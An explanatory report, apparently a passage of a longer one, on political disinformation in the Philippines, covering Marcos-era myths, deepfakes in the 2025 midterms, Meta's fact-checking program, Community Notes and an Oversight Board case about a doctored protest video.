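Some researchers think the focus on platforms reverses cause and effect. Cabañes and Santiago (2023), in *Consuming Digital Disinformation*, interviewed members of Manila's "precarious middle class", people who can afford an occasional Starbucks but could easily lose that lifestyle. Many felt let down by the democracy that followed the 1986 revolution, and blamed squabbling elites and undisciplined fellow citizens. Those who supported the Marcoses wanted a strong leader to deal with both.

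Luz, a 40-year-old financial adviser, believed that martial law had been a golden age. Her grandparents had told her about the curfews but also said that life had been very good. Jennilyn, 29, knew from her parents that people had lost freedoms under Marcos Sr., but she thought Filipinos had needed the discipline. Both women's views matched the online propaganda, but both could also cite their families. The interviewers also found that disinformation about relations with China reinforced people's prejudices without changing whether they supported Duterte.

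Audiences can also enjoy a story without believing it. In *From Disinformation to Influence Operations*, Fallorina, Lanuza and colleagues (2023) met people who took the Marcos gold myth literally, others who doubted it, and many in between. Some enjoyed talking about what they would do with a million pesos.

The best reply to the sceptics is that grievances don't determine which candidate a voter will support. Someone fed up with corrupt elites might have turned to Pacquiao or another strongman, but years of videos about gold and golden ages gave them a reason to turn to a Marcos. A University of the Philippines study that included a pre-election survey, *Social media fueled widespread dissemination of disinformation narratives* (2024), combines the two explanations. It found that social media was critical in spreading the narratives and mobilising voters, and argued that the narratives caught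 on largely because of existing political conditions and changes in how people got their information.

Cabañes and Santiago accept part of this. They found that the wish for a strong leader made some people receptive to false history, which made them more open to Marcos Jr. One interviewee, Marisol, preferred vloggers to the mainstream media because she wanted to hear "from the source itself".

Marcos's steady lead in the surveys is consistent with persuasion that takes years, but this is very hard to test. Rappler traces the pro-Marcos network on Facebook back to 2014, so a proper study would have had to follow the same voters for about eight years and record what each of them saw, which none of these studies did. They are good evidence that social media helped to rehabilitate the Marcos name, but much weaker evidence that Marcos would have lost without it.

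### The May 2025 midterms

VERA Files flagged only one deepfake in the 2022 election, a doctored video of Marcos Sr. By May 2025, AI-made video and audio had become more common and more targeted, according to *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* by Pipo Gonzales and Yvonne Chua (2025). Simple edits of the kind used on the priest's homily were still more widespread than AI fakes. (Pipo Gonzales is a journalism lecturer who shares a surname with Rappler's technology editor.)

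TikTok had grown to 62.3 million adult users in the Philippines by early 2025, according to Asia News Network's *From trends to truth*. The company said it had removed three covert networks and more than a million fake or spam accounts before the midterm elections, the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down covert influence networks targeting Philippines midterm elections* reports. Each network had only dozens of accounts, with thousands of followers. The Reuters Institute noted that YouTube disabled SMNI's accounts in February 2025 and Facebook suspended SMNI in March. Gaw and her colleagues had included SMNI among the channels they studied nearly three years earlier.

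Covert advertising also continued. The Influence Industry Project cites an investigation that found advertisers posing as media outlets had spent more than 48 million pesos on political ads. Pangilinan, Robredo's running mate in 2022 and a target in the fake pink-mask video, still finished fifth in the Senate race, and Bam Aquino, another opposition candidate, came second. The Senate race has twelve winners, so it's much easier to win than a presidential race. New smear campaigns against both men appeared after the results.

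## Meta's end to US fact-checking and what it meant for Philippine fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States. The decision was part of Gonzales's beat, but no article about it carries their confirmed byline. In a company statement, Rappler said it was "dismayed" and accused Meta of undermining the credibility of journalists and fact-checkers, according to *Rappler, Vera Files respond to Meta discontinuing fact-checkers* (2025). In an interview, Maria Ressa vowed to do everything she could to "ensure information integrity", The Star reported.

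The announcement affected ten American partners, including PolitiFact, which is owned by the journalism institute Poynter. Meta had similar arrangements in about 119 countries, according to Poynter (2025). Philippine fact-checkers therefore kept their contracts, but they now worked for a company whose chief executive had publicly dismissed the value of their work.

### How the program works

Meta began its fact-checking program in December 2016, after critics blamed Facebook for spreading false stories during that year's American election. The program still runs outside the United States, and the Oversight Board's November 2025 ruling, *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, describes how it works there.

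Meta's software identifies posts that may be false, using signals such as users flagging a post or commenting that they don't believe it, and puts them in a queue. Fact-checkers choose which ones to review, and can also look for posts themselves. They research the claim and rate the post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. If nobody picks a post within seven days, it drops out of the queue, because most views come in the first few days.

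Meta decides what happens to a post after fact-checkers rate it. It adds a label with their findings, and if the rating is False, Altered or Partly False, it may also show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an ad. Its software then looks for copies of the post and gives them the same rating.

Fact-checkers can't rate opinions, and they can't rate a post just for being made with AI if Meta has already labelled it as such. They also can't rate anything politicians say, which leaves a large gap in a country where politicians help to spread false history. A fact-checker can rate a supporter's video about a golden age under Marcos Sr., but not a senator's post making the same claim.

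In 2022 Meta said it had put more than $100 million into programs supporting fact-checking since 2016, according to the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*. To qualify, an organisation needs certification from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or, in Europe, from a similar body.

### Bias and censorship

Zuckerberg said fact-checking had led to "too much censorship", according to the University of Melbourne's *Meta is abandoning fact checking*. He also called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they created, BusinessWorld reported. Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and the timing made a link to Meta's decision plausible. When a reporter asked Trump whether the decision was a response to his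 threats, he guessed that it was, answering "Probably, yeah", according to PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership*.

In a reply published by Poynter, the fact-checkers said they "never censored anything". They are right that they didn't remove posts. Meta does that under its own rules, so if it had been deleting too many by mistake, ending fact-checking wouldn't fix that. But a False rating could sharply reduce a post's audience, which may matter to the user almost as much as removal. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without telling users or letting them appeal.

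On bias, the Reuters Institute pointed to a major American study which found that right-leaning users shared more misinformation than left-leaning users and that fact-checkers checked them more often. That could explain why conservatives felt singled out even if the fact-checkers were fair, but it doesn't prove that every choice of what to check was fair. Zuckerberg's complaint was about the United States in particular and is no reason to think that AFP, Rappler or VERA Files was biased.

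Even so, his words could do damage in the Philippines. The chair of a journalists' union there told BusinessWorld that the decision was part of a long campaign to discredit fact-checking and legitimate news.

### Notes written by users

Meta replaced the American program with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that adults with an account more than six months old can apply to write notes of up to 500 characters, each with a link to a source. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful or not. To decide whether to publish it, the software looks for agreement between people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings, so a majority alone isn't enough.

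Suppose a video claimed that the Marcos family owns a million tons of gold, and someone in the Philippines wrote a note correcting it. If Marcos's critics found the note helpful and his supporters didn't, Meta probably wouldn't publish it, however good its source. A fact-checker could rate the video False without anyone's approval.

A note also doesn't affect how many people see the post. Fact-checkers can rate ads, but notes can't appear on them. However, users can add notes to politicians' posts, which would be a real improvement for the Philippines.

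Celine Samson, who heads online verification at VERA Files, told the Reuters Institute that she was "very sceptical" of Community Notes, though she did not totally discount the idea. In her experience, some people refuse to believe a fact-check however many sources it gives. This is already a problem for her own work, but under Community Notes those people would also help decide whether anyone else sees the correction.

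### How well labels and notes work

Meta has published little that would let outsiders compare the two systems. In VERA Files' *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers*, the fact-checkers said research showed that labels reduced both belief in false posts and sharing of them. They also complained that Meta had repeatedly failed to give them enough data on the program's results. The fact-checkers had contracts to protect, but the data they wanted could have weakened their case.

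In 2025 Meta said it had published only 6% of the Community Notes that users had written, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. By September 2026 the program had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published more than 50,000 notes. Over 200 million Americans had seen at least one note that July.

*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares those 50,000 notes with the 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried a fact-checking label in 2025. The ratio is almost a thousand to one, but the two figures count different things. The European figure includes every copy that Meta's software labelled automatically, while the American one counts notes, and a single note can appear on several posts. Mündges says that each copy of a post needs its own note, but Meta's current rules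 let its software attach a note to near-identical posts if enough contributors agree. Even so, waiting for that agreement is a serious disadvantage when hundreds of pages are posting the same fake.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, ran a more useful test on Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. Just 3.0% of them had notes. The rate on X was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

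Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the American fact-checking program, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sides may be right, because users could be adding many notes to posts that AFP never looked at, which a test based on AFP's choices would not count. But vaccines and voter fraud are well-known topics, so the gaps are worrying.

Notes may also come too late. On X they take an average of 14 days to appear, according to LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers with an interest in the outcome. If Meta's notes were nearly that slow, most people would see the false post before the correction. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, raised the same concerns about delays and the small number of published notes. The Board didn't assess how well the American system worked,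 because Meta had given it only limited data, in confidence.

Meta could have used both systems. The fact-checkers' letter said notes could run alongside professional checks, and notes often cite fact-checkers' work.

### What Philippine fact-checkers stood to lose

Sources differ on how many Philippine fact-checking partners Meta had. The Oversight Board's ruling refers to "all three of Meta's fact-checkers in the country", meaning AFP, Rappler and VERA Files. Asia Sentinel's *Meta’s Breakup With US Fact-Checkers* describes VERA Files as one of four organisations, together with Rappler, PressOne.PH and MindaNews. This list leaves out AFP, so it probably covers local fact-checking groups rather than Meta's contractors.

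Immediately after the announcement, Meta told VERA Files that its 2025 agreement was unchanged, according to Canadian Filipino Net's *News and Views from Manila* (2025). Meta also said it had "no immediate plan" to end fact-checking outside the United States. That wording did not rule out doing so later, and many fact-checkers expected their current contracts to be their last.

It isn't clear how much money the Philippine groups stood to lose. The Reuters Institute spoke to seven organisations in six countries, including VERA Files. Several wouldn't say what share of their income came from Meta, citing non-disclosure agreements. Those that gave an indication put it at roughly 20% to 30%. None expected to close, but a group like VERA Files, which has around 15 journalists, could have to cut several jobs if it lost a quarter of its income.

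The money may have had drawbacks too. Organisations that demand openness from Meta are in an awkward position when they sign agreements that keep their own dealings with it secret. The program also steers fact-checkers towards some kinds of work and away from others. VERA Files had produced in-depth reports for ten years before it joined in 2018, and had tracked false statements by public officials since 2016. Meta's program exempts politicians, so it doesn't cover much of VERA Files' work on officials' statements.

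Ellen Tordesillas seemed to have that longer history in mind when she wrote, in *No letup in truth telling for VERA Files* (2025), that after the initial jolt the organisation's staff had reminded themselves of what it was before Meta. Kemi Busari, who edits the Nigerian fact-checking site Dubawa, told the Reuters Institute that fact-checking "should never be a business". But the head of a Brazilian partner said working with Meta had let it reach people it couldn't have reached before. For a small newsroom in Manila, a label on Facebook probably reaches far more of the people who saw the lie than an article on its own website.

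In Manila, Meta was still praising its fact-checking program three months after Zuckerberg's announcement. *Meta boasts ties with Philippine fact-checkers* (Flores, 2025) reports that the company presented the program to a congressional hearing on 8 April as a critical defence against disinformation. Rafael Frankel, Meta's head of public policy for Southeast Asia, attended to explain the company's approach. This praise is hard to reconcile with the claim that fact-checkers destroy trust in the US, unless Meta thinks the Philippine ones are much better.

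### A Serbian protest becomes a Duterte rally

A case from March 2025 shows how the program could fail even when fact-checkers did their job. A few days after Duterte's arrest, a Facebook user reshared an eight-second video of a crowd carrying signs and the Serbian flag, apparently at an anti-corruption protest in Serbia. Someone had added the word "Netherland" across the picture and chants of "Duterte!" to make it look like a rally near the International Criminal Court. They had also added "Bayan Ko", a patriotic song popular at protests against Marcos Sr. in the 1980s.

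The original post had about 100,000 views. Meta's software flagged it, temporarily showed it lower in feeds outside the United States and put it in the fact-checkers' queue, but no fact-checker rated it. The three Philippine partners had already rated similar videos False, but the software didn't recognise this one as a copy because those versions didn't have the song or had different captions. A user reported the reshared post and appealed when Meta took no action, but a human reviewer left it up.

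In November 2025 the Oversight Board agreed that the post should stay up, because Meta removes only certain falsehoods, such as those that could lead to imminent violence or interfere with voting. But it found that Meta should have added a "High-Risk" label, which warns people trying to share a post that it may have been digitally altered. Meta argued that the May election was still two months away, which left time for others to correct the record. The Board replied that the arrest of a former president was a critical event in itself, and that Meta should have marked the post as urgent for the fact-checkers.

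The Board also thought the video was close enough to the earlier ones to get the same False rating. It recognised that with looser matching, the software might put that rating on a video that used the same footage to expose the fake. It recommended that Meta explain its labels more clearly and build a separate queue of posts that resemble ones already checked.

Rappler objected to the Board's first notice of the case, from July 2025. The Board wrote that fact-checkers decide which posts to review and hadn't rated this one. Rappler (2025) took this to mean that they had chosen to ignore the post, and replied, "This is not true." It had published a fact-check of the video on 13 March, two days after the arrest, and had rated Facebook posts that carried it. Rappler said that nobody could find every version by hand and that Meta was supposed to use AI for that.

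The notice was accurate but incomplete. It mentioned that fact-checkers had rated similar footage, but a reader could easily have blamed them for the missing label. According to the November ruling, however, the queue held too many posts for fact-checkers to review this one, which is much closer to Rappler's account.

Rappler also wanted Meta to remove the whole set of videos as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Facebook's term for accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are. As evidence, it cited anonymous accounts and repeated postings of slightly different versions. The edits are good evidence that whoever made the video meant to deceive people, but weaker evidence of coordination, because ordinary Duterte supporters could have found the video and shared it. The Board urged Meta to enforce its rules on such networks, but didn't find that this post belonged to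 one.

In *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta classed both recommendations as "work Meta already does" and said fact-checkers already had a tool for finding similar posts. If so, the tool doesn't seem to have helped much here, since Rappler said it found further unrated versions only after getting extra search keywords from the Board's notice.

### The program in late 2026

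Meta has not announced an end to fact-checking in the Philippines or a date for bringing Community Notes there. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and said there were "no changes to other countries at this time". Fact-checking continues in the 16 countries during the test, but Meta hopes notes will eventually make it unnecessary, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board responded by urging Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement.

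The Oversight Board cited media reports that Meta had renewed contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026 with less money. The reports cover these partners in general, so they don't show how large any cut was at Rappler or VERA Files.

The Philippines looks like a poor candidate for an early switch to Community Notes. The Board advised Meta to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, because such networks could use their accounts to rate notes as well as write posts. It also warned about places whose divisions don't fit on a single scale. Philippine politics now has a Marcos camp, a Duterte camp and an opposition that distrusts both, so software designed to detect agreement between two sides might give wrong results. Community Notes also works in only six languages, and Filipino isn't one of them.

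In June 2026 Meta accepted only part of the Board's advice. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* says the company will consider the Board's criteria, including whether to delay notes around elections, but doesn't promise to exclude any particular kind of country. The next Philippine presidential election is in May 2028, so Meta has time to make the change well before the campaign.

The Philippine government has been pressing Meta to act faster on harmful content. On 24 November 2026, the two signed an agreement to cooperate against online scams, AI-generated deepfakes and child exploitation, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Meta sign online safety deal after months of talks* (2026). In VERA Files' *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, Docot (2026) argues that Meta pays creators for views and engagement even as AI-generated disinformation spreads, and that creators have already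 earned their money by the time the truth comes out.
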